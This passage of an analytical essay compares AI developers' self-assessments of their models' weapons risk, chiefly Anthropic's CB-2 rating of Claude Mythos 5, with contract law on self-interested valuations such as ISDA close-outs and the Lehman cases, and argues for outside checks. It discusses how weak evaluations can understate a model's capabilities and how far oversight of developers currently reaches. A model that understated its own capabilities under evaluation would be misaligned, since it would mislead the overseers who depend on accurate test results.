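# AI developers' assessments of their own risks: good faith, commercial reasonableness and outside checks

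## What developers decide about their own risk, and who relies on it

Companies that build the most capable AI models also judge how dangerous those models are. Before a release, their staff test whether the model could break into computer systems, work against its own operators or help someone make a weapon. The company then decides whether to release it and with what protections. A self-assessment is the developer's finding about how dangerous its model is and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Governments, customers, insurers and investors largely depend on this finding because few of them can examine the model or the test records themselves.

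Several developers set out their rules in advance in a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, explains the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability, such as biological knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. When a developer releases a model, it reports the test results and risk ratings in a system card. Some of the evidence may come from a third-party assessor, an outside body that tests a model or checks the developer's claims about it.

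### The rating of Claude Mythos 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with filters that catch requests in sensitive areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant filters, went to a small group of vetted partners. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic rated the underlying model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training in making known weapons, and Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached it. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it when a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models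 and placed the model near the border. It also wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The best evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise in plant biology. Six PhD-level biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other three beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools. Another trial, in which five three-person teams used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, provided evidence against the model having reached CB-2. All five teams chose the same class of agent, and stress-testing found critical gaps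 in every plan. Reviewers also found that the model rarely produced a truly new approach and often kept executing a plan after detecting a flaw in it.

Reaching a verdict from those results required judgment. Anthropic could not build and test the model's biological designs, so it had to decide how much a two-day exercise on rice reveals about weapons. It gave less weight to impressive short-term results because, in its experience, AI systems do worse in real work than on well-specified tests. Another honest assessor might have trusted the rice exercise more and concluded that the model crossed the CB-2 threshold. The defensible range is the set of values that an honest assessor using reasonable methods could report for the same risk. For Mythos 5, that range plausibly includes values on both sides of the threshold, so Anthropic's choice within it determined which obligations applied.

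Those obligations are fairly light. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which left CB-2 unchanged from June, Anthropic commits to two steps if a model is over the threshold. It will extend its "ASL-3" protections (filters, access controls and security measures) to a wider set of uses, and share warnings about specific threats with policymakers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the outside research organisation GovAI, describes the ASL-3 protections as a minimum that Anthropic keeps whatever its competitors do. Anthropic had already added new biology filters to Fable 5, so a finding over the threshold would have changed little for that model.

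Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the weights of models past CB-2, the files that make up the model, at roughly the fourth of RAND's five security levels. It does not bind itself to that recommendation, but it promises to discuss publicly whether it meets the standard for any threshold it has crossed. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 security for Mythos 5 and conceded that a determined state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unprotected biological abilities. If it had found that Mythos 5 crossed CB-2, it would have had to publicly compare that concession with its own recommendation.

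Anthropic also writes the threshold, and it had revised this one two weeks earlier. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model reached the novel-weapons threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. On May 26, Anthropic (2026) announced a revision meant to track the threat more closely. Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for scarce experts, but the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19.

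Critics had already objected when Anthropic applied the new wording to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and the change a weakening of the policy. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* similarly argues that Anthropic presented a higher bar as a clarification. The critics are right that the new wording requires more capability, but it also requires less damage, so the threshold is not strictly harder to reach. Anthropic's June remark about well-resourced attackers comes close to the capability that the April wording described. Still, the published evidence does not settle whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old line, and the timing alone does not prove a motive.

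### Who acts on a rating

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings for a system card, colleagues criticise the findings, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety framework, makes the final determination. For the broader Risk Reports, published every three to six months, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. The same two people judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and decide what the company may then develop or deploy. Other developers may give this job to a release committee.

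Regulators also rely on developers' assessments of their own risks. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate the systemic risks of those models (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). Much of the regulator's evidence therefore comes from the companies it regulates. Customers such as hospitals have to decide whether to use a model for sensitive work, and insurers whether to cover the resulting losses and at what price. Investors have to judge whether a planned release will go ahead and earn what the company expects. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that all of these groups need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist.

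Those who rely on developers' risk assessments often get a description in words instead of a number. Anthropic, for example, rated the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. An insurer cannot calculate a premium from that rating without adding its own guess.

Developers benefit financially from a lower risk rating. Safeguards make the product worse for some paying customers. On cybersecurity tasks, for example, Fable 5 performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because the filters send such requests to that model. Anthropic acknowledged that it had prioritized broad coverage over precision in these filters to launch sooner. A lower rating can let a developer use fewer filters, which pleases customers, or reduce security or release the model more widely, which saves or earns money directly.

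A developer's assessment of its own risk can also spare it outside scrutiny. Anthropic's current policy requires a full external review when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has found to cross its threshold for automating AI research. Otherwise, a review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body attached to the company, asks for one.

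None of this shows that Anthropic biased the Mythos 5 rating in its own favor. It restricted biology in Fable 5 even though it had found that the CB-2 threshold had not been crossed, giving up some of the benefit of a lower rating. That is some evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Anthropic lowered the rating to avoid restrictions, but it is weak evidence about security, where the savings would be larger and harder to see.

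### Honesty, method and visibility

Whether a rating deserves belief depends on whether the assessor is honest, whether the method is sound, and whether an outsider can tell if both are true. These questions are easy to confuse.

An honest assessor can still use a poor method. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. The company thought the effect on its results was probably small, but tests without these techniques err towards making a model look safer than it is.

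Mougan and colleagues argue that an evaluation should reflect real-world conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, bear on the specific risk in question, and meet the standards of measurement science. The second criterion is already proving hard to meet. Anthropic reports that its recent models have passed the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research ability, so it no longer relies on those tests in its decisions. For Mythos 5, it relied instead on its staff's experience of working with the model, examples of mistakes from 886 everyday uses, and the overall trend in capability. In February, Anthropic said that ruling out that an earlier model had reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

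Outsiders can partly check a developer's risk assessment using what it publishes. When Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, it again placed the model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent reading of the public evidence, reaches the same conclusion. The reviewers had reservations about the method. Only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons, and in one test of biological design the human participants had, by the reviewers' estimate, two to ten times the model's resources, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Their strongest objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its chemical and biological findings against non-public evidence, although it had given outside testers a near-final version of the model for other risks. The reviewers' agreement lends Anthropic's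 conclusion some support, but they relied on its published account and could not have known if it left out an awkward result.

Contract law has long dealt with people who must judge a matter in which they have a stake, and it holds them to two standards. The first, good faith, means honesty in making the judgment, though some laws also require people to observe standards of fair dealing. A seller who sets a value is honest if she believes in it, even if it is badly wrong, and dishonest if she privately thinks it is too high, even if the market later proves her right. For Mythos 5, the good-faith question would be whether the officer who made the CB-2 determination believed it. This standard mostly doesn't cover the quality of the tests.

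Commercial reasonableness requires a procedure, and often a result, that reasonable market participants would accept. An assessor who sincerely believes that one phone call is enough to value an office building still fails the standard if competent sellers would have ordered an appraisal. Courts apply the standard more or less strictly depending on the contract. It works best in trades with settled practices to compare against, and AI evaluation has few. Mougan and colleagues found no clear, scientifically grounded way to decide how much evaluation a regulator may proportionately demand, and a judge deciding what a reasonable developer does would have only a handful of companies to look at.

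Neither standard lets an outsider see the assessment. Someone who suspects a false or careless rating may have to start a legal dispute before seeing the records that would prove it.

### Who should hold the judgment

The case for leaving the judgment with the developer rests on knowledge, access and speed. Anthropic maintains that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. When it gave up prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that fixed tests may miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that the most accurate tests change too often for even its own board to approve them in advance. A legislature would be even slower to approve them. The developer also has information that outside assessors lack, such as what it has seen in months of internal use and unpublished measures of how fast its own research is moving. Mougan and colleagues note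 that outside checks also impose burdens that EU regulators must weigh, including access to sensitive parts of a model and disruption to its deployment. Anthropic also says that a framework it writes and applies itself has worked as a "forcing function" for safety work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities.

The argument against relying on developers' assessments of their own risks is that developers have a stake in the results. Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They argue that publishing more does not solve the problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its result applies more widely, or whether the company softened or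 withheld bad findings. They want independent auditors to examine the confidential material under strict terms, as financial auditors do.

This answers the arguments from knowledge and access well, since an auditor can get both from the developer, but it answers the argument from speed less well. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. They propose continuous monitoring as a remedy, but that would need a much larger audit industry than exists now.

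The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably, eventually, determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. The camps still disagree about what should happen before such bodies exist and how much outside checks can achieve in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and an auditor could rule out material deception by the company only at the highest.

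## How a contract lets an interested party set a price, and what courts require of it

The standard contract for derivatives lets one of the two parties make a contested judgment in which it has money at stake. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an exchange rate or the number of homeowners who stop paying their mortgages. In a swap, a common kind of derivative, two parties agree to exchange payments, sometimes for decades. If one of them goes bankrupt partway through, somebody has to put a price on the remaining payments. Most swaps have no published price, and every dollar added to the figure comes from one party and goes to the other.

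Many of these trades use the 1992 or 2002 edition of the ISDA Master Agreement, a standard form written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association. Parties still use the 2002 edition, as Royal Bank of Canada did in June 2026 in PMF 2026-1 PLC's *PMF 2026-1 Interest Rate Swap ISDA Master Agreement and Schedule* (2026). Under both editions, the price is usually set by a determining party, a party to the contract that has the right to set a value on which its own gain or loss depends. An AI developer that rates its own model is in a similar position, but the derivatives market has a longer record of what duties come with that power and what happens when someone challenges the party's figure.

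### An early termination, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer has a currency swap with a bank under the 2002 ISDA Master Agreement, and the bank files for bankruptcy. The filing is an event of default, so the manufacturer may give up to 20 days' notice to end every trade under the agreement. As the party that did not default, it becomes the determining party, which values the ended trades. GlobalCapital's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Made Simple* describes the aim as putting that party in the economic position it would have had if the trades had continued. If the swap was worth something to the bank on the day it ended, the manufacturer must pay the bank that value, so it gains from a low valuation.

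The agreement does not always rely on one party's figure. If a change in the law makes a trade illegal for both sides, each side calculates its own figure and they use the midpoint.

The manufacturer next collects evidence to work out the close-out amount, the sum owed when the contract ends early. Under the 2002 edition, this is what the manufacturer would lose or gain by replacing the terminated trades, or by obtaining their economic equivalent, in the conditions of the time. It may ask dealers what they would charge or pay for a replacement. Their quotes can be firm, meaning the dealer will trade at that price, or indicative, meaning the price is only an estimate. It may use market data from outsiders, such as interest rates and volatility measures. It may also use figures from its own trading desk or pricing model if it already uses them in its regular business to value similar trades,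 which would rule out a model built after the default to support a claim.

The manufacturer has to consider outside evidence (dealer quotes or market data) first, unless it reasonably believes, in good faith, that such evidence is not readily available or would give a commercially unreasonable result.

Under Section 6(d) of the agreement, the manufacturer must send the bank a statement as soon as it reasonably can. The statement gives the amount due and shows the calculation in reasonable detail, including the quotes, market data and internal information behind it. If a dealer has not confirmed a quote in writing, the bank has to accept the manufacturer's own records as conclusive evidence of what the dealer quoted.

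The form does not name anyone to settle a dispute over the figure. The bank's administrators can ask questions, bargain, withhold payment or go to court, usually in England or New York. A lawsuit gives them far more information than the statement did, because each side must then hand over internal documents, including emails in which its staff discussed what the trades were worth.

### From dealer averages to the close-out amount

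The 1992 edition had offered two methods, and the parties picked one when they signed. Under Market Quotation, the determining party asked four leading dealers to price a replacement. If all four replied, it dropped the highest and lowest quotes and averaged the other two. If three replied, it used the middle quote, and if fewer than three replied, the method failed. The determining party chose which dealers to ask but had no judgment to make after they replied.

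Under the other method, Loss, the determining party claimed whatever it "reasonably determines in good faith to be its total losses and costs". It could consult dealers but did not have to. Loss was also the fallback when Market Quotation failed.

Mondaq's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement* attributes the change of method to worries that meaningful quotes might be hard to get in a stressed market and that Loss was too subjective. Defaults tend to cluster in stressed markets, so the method based on quotes was most likely to fail when people most needed it. The 2002 edition still let the determining party choose among kinds of evidence, but required it to act in good faith and to use "commercially reasonable procedures in order to produce a commercially reasonable result". ISDA also published a protocol that lets firms with 1992 agreements switch to the new method without renegotiating each contract.

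Anthropic made a similar trade-off in 2024 when it gave up prespecified tests. However, when the derivatives industry made its method more flexible, it also adopted a stricter legal standard.

### How closely a court looks

The least demanding standard is honesty, under which a court would ask only whether the determining party believed its own figure. The size of the figure is still evidence of whether it did, since a party is unlikely to believe that a sound bond is worthless.

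English courts impose modest requirements even when the contract sets none. In 2008 they had to decide what duties a bank had to its counterparty when the contract let it value assets and set no conditions. Socimer International Bank had agreed to buy securities from Standard Bank and, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter, owed about $24.5 million. When the arrangement ended, Standard had to credit a portfolio of assets against the debt, and the contract provided that their value "shall be determined on the date of termination by Seller". Standard was the seller, so the lower its valuation, the more Socimer still owed.

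In *Socimer International Bank Limited (in liquidation) v Standard Bank London Ltd* (2008), the Court of Appeal held that Standard owed Socimer "an honest, but otherwise subjective valuation", in Inner Temple Library's words. Standard could not act arbitrarily, perversely or capriciously. Under this limit, which lawyers call rationality, the party making the decision loses only if no reasonable person in its position could have reached it. Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2014) describes this as a low threshold that is hard to challenge successfully, though it names one successful challenge, in a 2012 case between WestLB and Nomura.

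The UK Supreme Court made the test somewhat more searching in *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015). Mr Braganza, a chief engineer, disappeared from a BP tanker. His contract denied his widow a death benefit if, in the company's opinion, he had died through his own wilful act, and BP concluded that he had killed himself. By three votes to two, the judges held that BP could not rely on that conclusion. Lady Hale pointed out that a party deciding on both sides' rights has a conflict of interest. She held that a court should examine the decision-maker's reasoning as well as its conclusion, including whether it considered the relevant factors and ignored irrelevant ones. BP had relied on an internal inquiry meant mainly to improve safety on its ships, and it had not asked whether the evidence was strong enough to support a finding as improbable as suicide.

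Braganza involved an employee, and judges may be less protective of banks. But an assessor can still use a poor process to reach an opinion that some reasonable person might share. That concern applies to a developer's self-assessment that draws on tests designed for another purpose.

The objective test is the strictest, because the court decides for itself whether the procedure and the result were reasonable. In Socimer, Lord Justice Rix adopted Lord Justice Laws's explanation, given during argument, that the rationality test leaves the decision with the party that made it, whereas the objective test makes the court the decision-maker. Any value in the defensible range passes the rationality test but may fail the objective one. Much of the litigation about self-interested valuations is therefore about which of the two tests the words of a contract call for.

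### Lehman Brothers v National Power

The English High Court did not consider the meaning of the 2002 wording until 2018, in *Lehman Brothers Special Financing v National Power Corporation*. National Power, a state-owned Philippine company, had borrowed in dollars and wanted protection against a fall in the peso. According to Schindlers' *Lehman Brothers Special Financing Inc. v National Power Corporation and another* (2019), a swap signed in 2007 required Lehman to pay National Power $100 million in 2028. National Power was to pay a premium twice a year and, in 2028, the dollar value of roughly 4.5 billion pesos.

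Lehman's US derivatives company filed for bankruptcy on October 3, 2008. National Power sent its notice two weeks later and ended the swap on November 3. That day it obtained indicative quotes for a replacement from three banks, according to Travers Smith's *High Court confirms objective standard of reasonableness*. The same banks gave firm quotes on November 7, and a week later National Power entered into a new swap with UBS, which had offered the best terms. In January 2009 it demanded from Lehman the extra cost of the UBS deal, about $3.46 million.

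Lehman disputed the figure and sued in 2015. It relied on a model to argue that National Power owed it $12.8 million. National Power then withdrew its original figure, almost eight years after sending it, and demanded $10.8 million. *English High Court determines meaning of Close-Out provisions* (2018), published by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented National Power, attributes the new figure to an indicative quote that UBS gave on the day the swap ended. Travers Smith attributes it to all three indicative quotes. The two sides were now $23.6 million apart over a $100 million swap, and each had a method that produced its number.

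National Power argued that its first statement was invalid because it left out part of the premium that had built up before termination, so it still had a valuation to make. Mr Justice Knowles rejected this. He held that ending the swap and sending the statement had changed the legal relationship between the parties, and neither party could reverse that alone. If the figure was wrong, the parties could agree on a correction or a court could work out the correct one. A revised statement could be evidence of the correct figure, but it could not replace the original statement.

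This rule prevents a determining party from searching for a better number once it knows how the dispute is going. Simmons & Simmons' *High Court restricts re-calculation of termination amount and interprets Close-out Amount* (2018) notes that firms often reserve the right to revise these statements when they send them, and doubts that such a reservation still works. A party that honestly discovers an error in its own favor therefore needs the other side's agreement or a judge's ruling to revise its statement, just as an opportunist who went looking for one would.

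National Power argued that the court should review the determination only for rationality. English courts had already held that the 1992 edition's definition of Loss, which used the words "reasonably determines in good faith", required no more than that. Knowles concluded from the 2002 change of wording and ISDA's guide to the new edition that the drafters had wanted more objectivity and transparency. According to Sidley's *English Court Rules on 2002 ISDA Master Close-Out Provisions* (2018), the determining party must use an objectively reasonable process and reach an objectively reasonable result. If it fails on either, the court makes the calculation.

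Knowles accepted that several results might be commercially reasonable in the same case. But Simmons & Simmons report that he did not think this let the determining party choose the one that suited it best, and he even doubted that the agreement gave it any discretion. Simmons & Simmons think he went too far, because the 2002 definition lets a party set aside quotes that it "reasonably believes in good faith" to be unsuitable, which sounds like the older, looser standard. Their criticism is fair but limited, since it gives the determining party some latitude in choosing evidence but little in deciding what number that evidence supports.

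National Power still won. The judge found that the price of the UBS deal was a proper basis for the close-out amount. He corrected for the missing premium and, by Travers Smith's account, also adjusted for an option in the new swap that the old one no longer contained. The result was about $2.14 million in National Power's favor, some 38% less than it had first claimed and far from what either side was demanding by the end. He could calculate this figure because a bank had made an actual trade within two weeks of the termination.

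He also warned that parties who want fully objective criteria "may need to do more than just use the word 'reasonable'". If a contract says only that an assessor must act reasonably, a court may apply the rationality test.

### Whose interests count

Good faith does not oblige a determining party to be neutral. The leading English case, *Barclays Bank v UniCredit Bank* (Court of Appeal, 2014), concerned consent rather than a valuation. UniCredit had paid Barclays to guarantee three portfolios of loans, which reduced the capital that regulators required UniCredit to hold. Allen & Overy's *Court of Appeals Interprets "Commercially Reasonable" in Complex Finance Transaction* reports that the longest guarantee ran for 19 years and that Barclays had booked five years' fees as profit at the outset. UniCredit could end the guarantees early if a change in regulation made them less useful, but only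 with Barclays's consent, which Barclays had to decide on "in a commercially reasonable manner". Barclays refused unless UniCredit compensated it for the lost fees.

Barclays won in both courts. Debevoise's *UK Court of Appeal Decides on Commercial Reasonableness* (2014) explains that the bank could prefer its own commercial interests to UniCredit's. Lord Justice Longmore could not see how a banker was supposed to balance the two. The court required Barclays to reach its decision in a commercially reasonable manner, but the outcome did not necessarily have to be reasonable. Burges Salmon's *When a contract requires you to be commercially reasonable* adds that an unreasonable outcome would lead a court to look critically at how the decision was reached.

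Lawyers have disagreed about what standard this sets. Macfarlanes' *Are you obliged to act reasonably* (2013) reports that the High Court judge held that passing the Socimer test was not enough, and asked whether a reasonable commercial person in Barclays's position might have decided as it did. Clifford Chance thought the appeal judgment probably required nothing beyond rationality. Simmons & Simmons' *FML Timeline* (2018), a catalogue of financial cases, describes the rule as allowing self-interest as long as the conduct is objectively reasonable. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because under any of these readings Barclays could openly admit its financial motive.

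The UniCredit case was about consent, so it is a limited guide to valuation. A party asked for consent is choosing what to do with its own right, and people normally make such choices for their own benefit. A valuation is a claim about what something is worth, and the claimant's preferences are no evidence for it. The 2002 agreement also requires a commercially reasonable result, which the UniCredit contract did not. A developer deciding when to launch a product resembles Barclays deciding whether to let UniCredit out of the guarantees, but when it reports how dangerous the product is, it is closer to National Power pricing a swap.

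### When the market disappears

The dispute between Lehman's London company and the insurer Assured shows what happens when the determining party's model can't be checked against anything outside it. The fullest account is *Lehman Bros. Intl. (Europe) (In Admin.) v AG Fin. Prods., Inc* (2023), from the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name.

Assured (through its subsidiary AG Financial Products) had sold Lehman credit default swaps, a form of protection against losses on debt, covering 28 securities backed by mortgages and business loans. Lehman paid regular premiums, and in return Assured would cover shortfalls in principal or interest, mostly as they fell due over the life of the securities. The contract used the 1992 edition with Market Quotation. Lehman went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in September 2008, and Assured ended the swaps on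 July 23, 2009.

Assured hired an adviser to run an auction for replacements, but none of the 11 potential bidders the adviser contacted made a bid. Without quotes, Assured could not use Market Quotation and fell back on Loss. It added up the premiums that Lehman would have paid over the remaining life of the swaps, about $48.2 million, subtracted the claims it expected to pay, about $27.6 million, and concluded that Lehman owed it $20.7 million. Lehman's experts modeled what market prices would have been, and Lehman claimed $485 million from Assured.

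Justice Melissa Crane wrote that she had begun the five-week trial doubting that Assured's figure could be reasonable, because the gap was so large. Lehman had to prove both that Assured's figure was unreasonable and that its own was reasonable, and she found that it had proved neither.

Crane reasoned, in part, that prices for such securities in mid-2009 had diverged from what the underlying loans were likely to pay, and that a hypothetical price for something nobody would bid on proved little. An Ontario court had reached a similar view in a case over swaps terminated in January 2009, in which Barclays put its loss at $1.2 billion and the other side at no more than $12,000. Lehman did have some indicative bids, but Nomura had disclaimed any accuracy in its bid, and someone at Lehman had written in an internal email that "any color is good color to us", even a price of zero. In another email,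 a month before the termination, a Lehman manager had called Assured a "litigation candidate". Crane concluded that Lehman had collected the bids to strengthen a lawsuit.

Crane also relied on the nature of Assured's business, which was collecting premiums and paying claims rather than trading swaps. Its loss when the swaps ended was therefore the difference between those two streams of money. She thought market prices would have been irrelevant to that loss even in a healthy market. Assured had also prepared market-based valuations of the swaps for its published accounts, and Lehman argued that these proved it could find market prices when it wanted to. Crane answered that those valuations served a different purpose. This part of the decision is the most uncomfortable for anyone who relies on a determining party, because it lets a firm keep one set of values for its accounts and assert another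 against its counterparty, provided that it can explain the difference.

She relied on more than Assured's own belief in the model. Assured had used the same method to decide which deals to insure and how much to set aside for claims. A committee of senior executives set the assumptions, an audit committee reviewed them, and the accounting firm PwC audited the reserves. The loan data came from Intex, a platform that Lehman's own experts recognised as an industry standard. Assured had these checks in place for its own reasons before its dispute with Lehman, and it would have lost money if it had fooled itself about defaults.

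Crane also compared Assured's central assumption with outside forecasts. Assured projected a default rate of 28% on the subprime mortgages behind the two riskiest swaps. The rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch projected 30%, 32% and 39%. Goldman Sachs projected losses of 18.2% to 27%, and Barclays 67%. Crane distrusted the Barclays figure because Barclays had bought Lehman's North American business, and because banks generally had reason to want large payouts from their insurers. The comparison is rougher than it looks because the decision mixes default rates with loss rates.

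She acknowledged that a couple of percentage points in this rate made a difference of hundreds of millions of dollars. She still found Assured's rate too close to the agencies' to be legally unreasonable, especially since the securities had protections that would absorb early losses. Assured therefore kept the benefit of an assumption slightly more favorable to itself than those of all three agencies. It also kept the benefit of waiting ten months to end the swaps, which let it use more encouraging data on house prices and lowered what it owed. Lehman did not argue at trial that the wait was in bad faith.

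In *Lehman Bros. Intl. (Europe) v AG Fin. Prods., Inc* (2024), the New York Appellate Division unanimously upheld the award of $20,663,300.20 plus interest. It rejected Lehman's argument that the result contradicted an earlier ruling in the same case, under which a reasonable loss should generally fall within the range of what the market would pay. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal in *Lehman Bros. Intl. (Europe) (in Administration) v AG Fin. Prods., Inc* (2025).

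The case also shows that courts can give the same words different meanings. English judges apply the rationality test to "reasonably determines in good faith", but in New York, Crane had to decide whether Assured's calculation was objectively reasonable. In *BDC Fin. LLC v Barclays Bank PLC* (2022), the New York Appellate Division sent another loss calculation to trial because the challenger's expert had raised real doubts about it. The trial had to decide whether the calculation was "reasonable under the circumstances", a phrase that also appears in the good-faith exception in California's AI safety law.

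Assured would very likely have passed the rationality test too, but in New York it had to withstand a much fuller examination, and Lehman could cross-examine the people who built the model.

### When the interested party is also the buyer

American law on secured loans uses a different check, set out in Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the US states have adopted with small variations. If a business borrower defaults, the lender can seize the collateral and sell it, and the borrower still owes any debt the sale does not cover. Every aspect of the sale must be commercially reasonable, including its method, timing and terms. A low price does not by itself make a sale unreasonable, even if the lender could have got more on another day.

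A lender could still hold a properly advertised sale, buy the collateral cheaply itself or through a sister company, and then pursue the borrower for an inflated balance. Section 9-615(f) largely prevents this. It applies if the buyer is the lender, a guarantor of the debt or someone related to the lender, and the price is significantly below the range that a proper sale to an outsider would have brought. The buyer keeps the collateral, but the court calculates the remaining debt as if an outsider had bought it in a proper sale.

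The borrower has to prove that the price was significantly too low, but it does not have to prove dishonesty or any flaw in the procedure. The official comment to the section explains that a lender that is also the buyer sometimes lacks the incentive to get a good price, so a sale can follow all the rules and still bring in too little. The rule therefore applies only when there is both a conflict of interest and a suspiciously low price. Outsiders can often observe both, which makes the rule a more practical check than good faith when the lender's motives are hard to prove.

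### The same four figures under each test

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of test matters. Firm A has ended a swap after Firm B defaulted, and A must pay B what the swap was worth to B. Three dealers tell A they would pay $9 million, $10 million and $14 million to take over B's side of the contract. A's own model gives $6 million, and A, which gains from a low figure, reports that amount.

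| Test | 6 (A's model) | 9 | 10 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Stands if A believed it | Stands if A believed it | Stands if A believed it | Stands if A believed it |
| Market Quotation (1992) | Falls | Falls | Stands | Falls |
| Rationality | Stands if A had a sensible reason to prefer its model | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Objective test (2002), working market | Falls | Depends on which quotes were firm | Depends on which quotes were firm | Stands if firm |
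| Objective test (2002), quotes unreliable | May stand | May stand | May stand | May stand |

A requirement of honesty does not by itself rule out any figure, because it depends on what A's traders believed. If they sincerely trusted their model, 6 meets the requirement, but if they privately thought the swap was worth 14, even 10 would be dishonest. Under Market Quotation, nobody's beliefs matter. With three replies, A drops the highest and the lowest and must pay the remaining one, 10.

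Under the rationality test, A can keep 6 if it has a reason that some sensible firm could accept, such as long experience that its model predicts these payments better than dealers do. A would probably lose if it had chosen the model because of the answer the model gave, or had never looked at the quotes. B would have to prove this, and A could supply a sensible reason afterwards more easily than B could disprove it. A's figure is worth $4 million more to A than the middle quote.

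Under the objective test, by contrast, 6 fails on procedure if dealers were trading normally, because A had no good ground to set their quotes aside. It probably fails on result too, because it is a third below the lowest quote. Nor can A choose 9 merely because it is the lowest quote. If the dealer who offered 14 would really have traded at that price, A could have collected 14 and replaced the swap. By paying B only 9, A would end up $5 million better off than if B had never defaulted. Similarly, National Power's UBS deal carried weight because it showed what a replacement actually cost. If the 14 was a rough estimate with disclaimers, like Nomura's bid, a court would give it little weight and would probably settle near 9 or 10.

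If the market had stopped working normally and the dealers' figures were unreliable, a court might still accept A's figure of 6, as it did Assured's. A would then need to show that it used the same model in its ordinary business and that its main assumptions were close to those of independent forecasters.

The Article 9 rule gives a different result with the same numbers. Suppose B owes A $20 million, and A sells B's collateral to its own sister company for $6 million when outsiders would have paid between $9 million and $14 million. A claims the remaining $14 million. If B shows that $6 million was significantly below the outsiders' range, and the court finds that an outsider would have paid $10 million, B owes only the remaining $10 million, even if A believed $6 million was a fair price.

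### What the method depends on

Courts can check a self-interested valuation when dealers will quote a price, or at least when somebody else has measured the same thing. Knowles could compare the valuation with the UBS trade. Crane had no usable price, but she had loan-by-loan data and several published forecasts of the same mortgages. Nobody outside Anthropic had published a competing rating of Claude Mythos 5 based on the same evidence, and no market puts a price on the chance that a model will help someone build a novel weapon. An outside assessor's rating would be the nearest thing to a dealer's quote, if the assessor had enough access and no reason to please the developer.

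The method also depends on an opponent with the money and the right to sue. Lehman's administrators thought they were owed $485 million, enough to justify paying experts and lawyers for years. They brought their case in 2011 and lost their last appeal in January 2025. Under the 2002 edition, such an opponent also receives the calculation before deciding whether to contest it. The people who would suffer most if an AI developer understated a catastrophic risk usually have no contract with the developer and receive no such calculation. A large customer or an insurer might have a contract, and could add a term requiring the developer to hand over the underlying results.

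Finally, the court must be able to produce a better figure, using a definition that neither side can change alone. Knowles could replace $3.46 million with $2.14 million because both figures measured the same thing, which the contract had defined. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons in words, against a threshold that it had reworded itself. A judge could examine whether that rating was honest, and perhaps whether the company followed its own procedure. To correct the rating, the judge would need a threshold that the developer could not rewrite and test records that someone else could reanalyse.

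## Why an interested party reports low, and what banks did

Courts review a self-interested valuation only after someone challenges it. Most risk reports are never challenged in court, so their accuracy depends largely on what the company expects to gain or lose from the number it reports.

### When honesty pays

Suppose a company knows that the true level of some risk is r. It can report r or a lower figure, r′. Reporting r′ gains it G, perhaps because it can skip a safeguard or start selling sooner. With probability p, someone later proves the report false and the company suffers a penalty, F, which covers everything it loses from exposure, including customers and any part of the gain it has to hand back. The expected penalty is p × F, so a company that cares only about money reports honestly only if p × F is at least G.

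*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) applies to banks a condition from the law-and-economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who studied when offenders will report themselves. The expected punishment for hiding something must be greater than what the offender would lose by admitting it. A regulator can meet this condition with frequent checks and modest fines, or with rare checks and very large fines.

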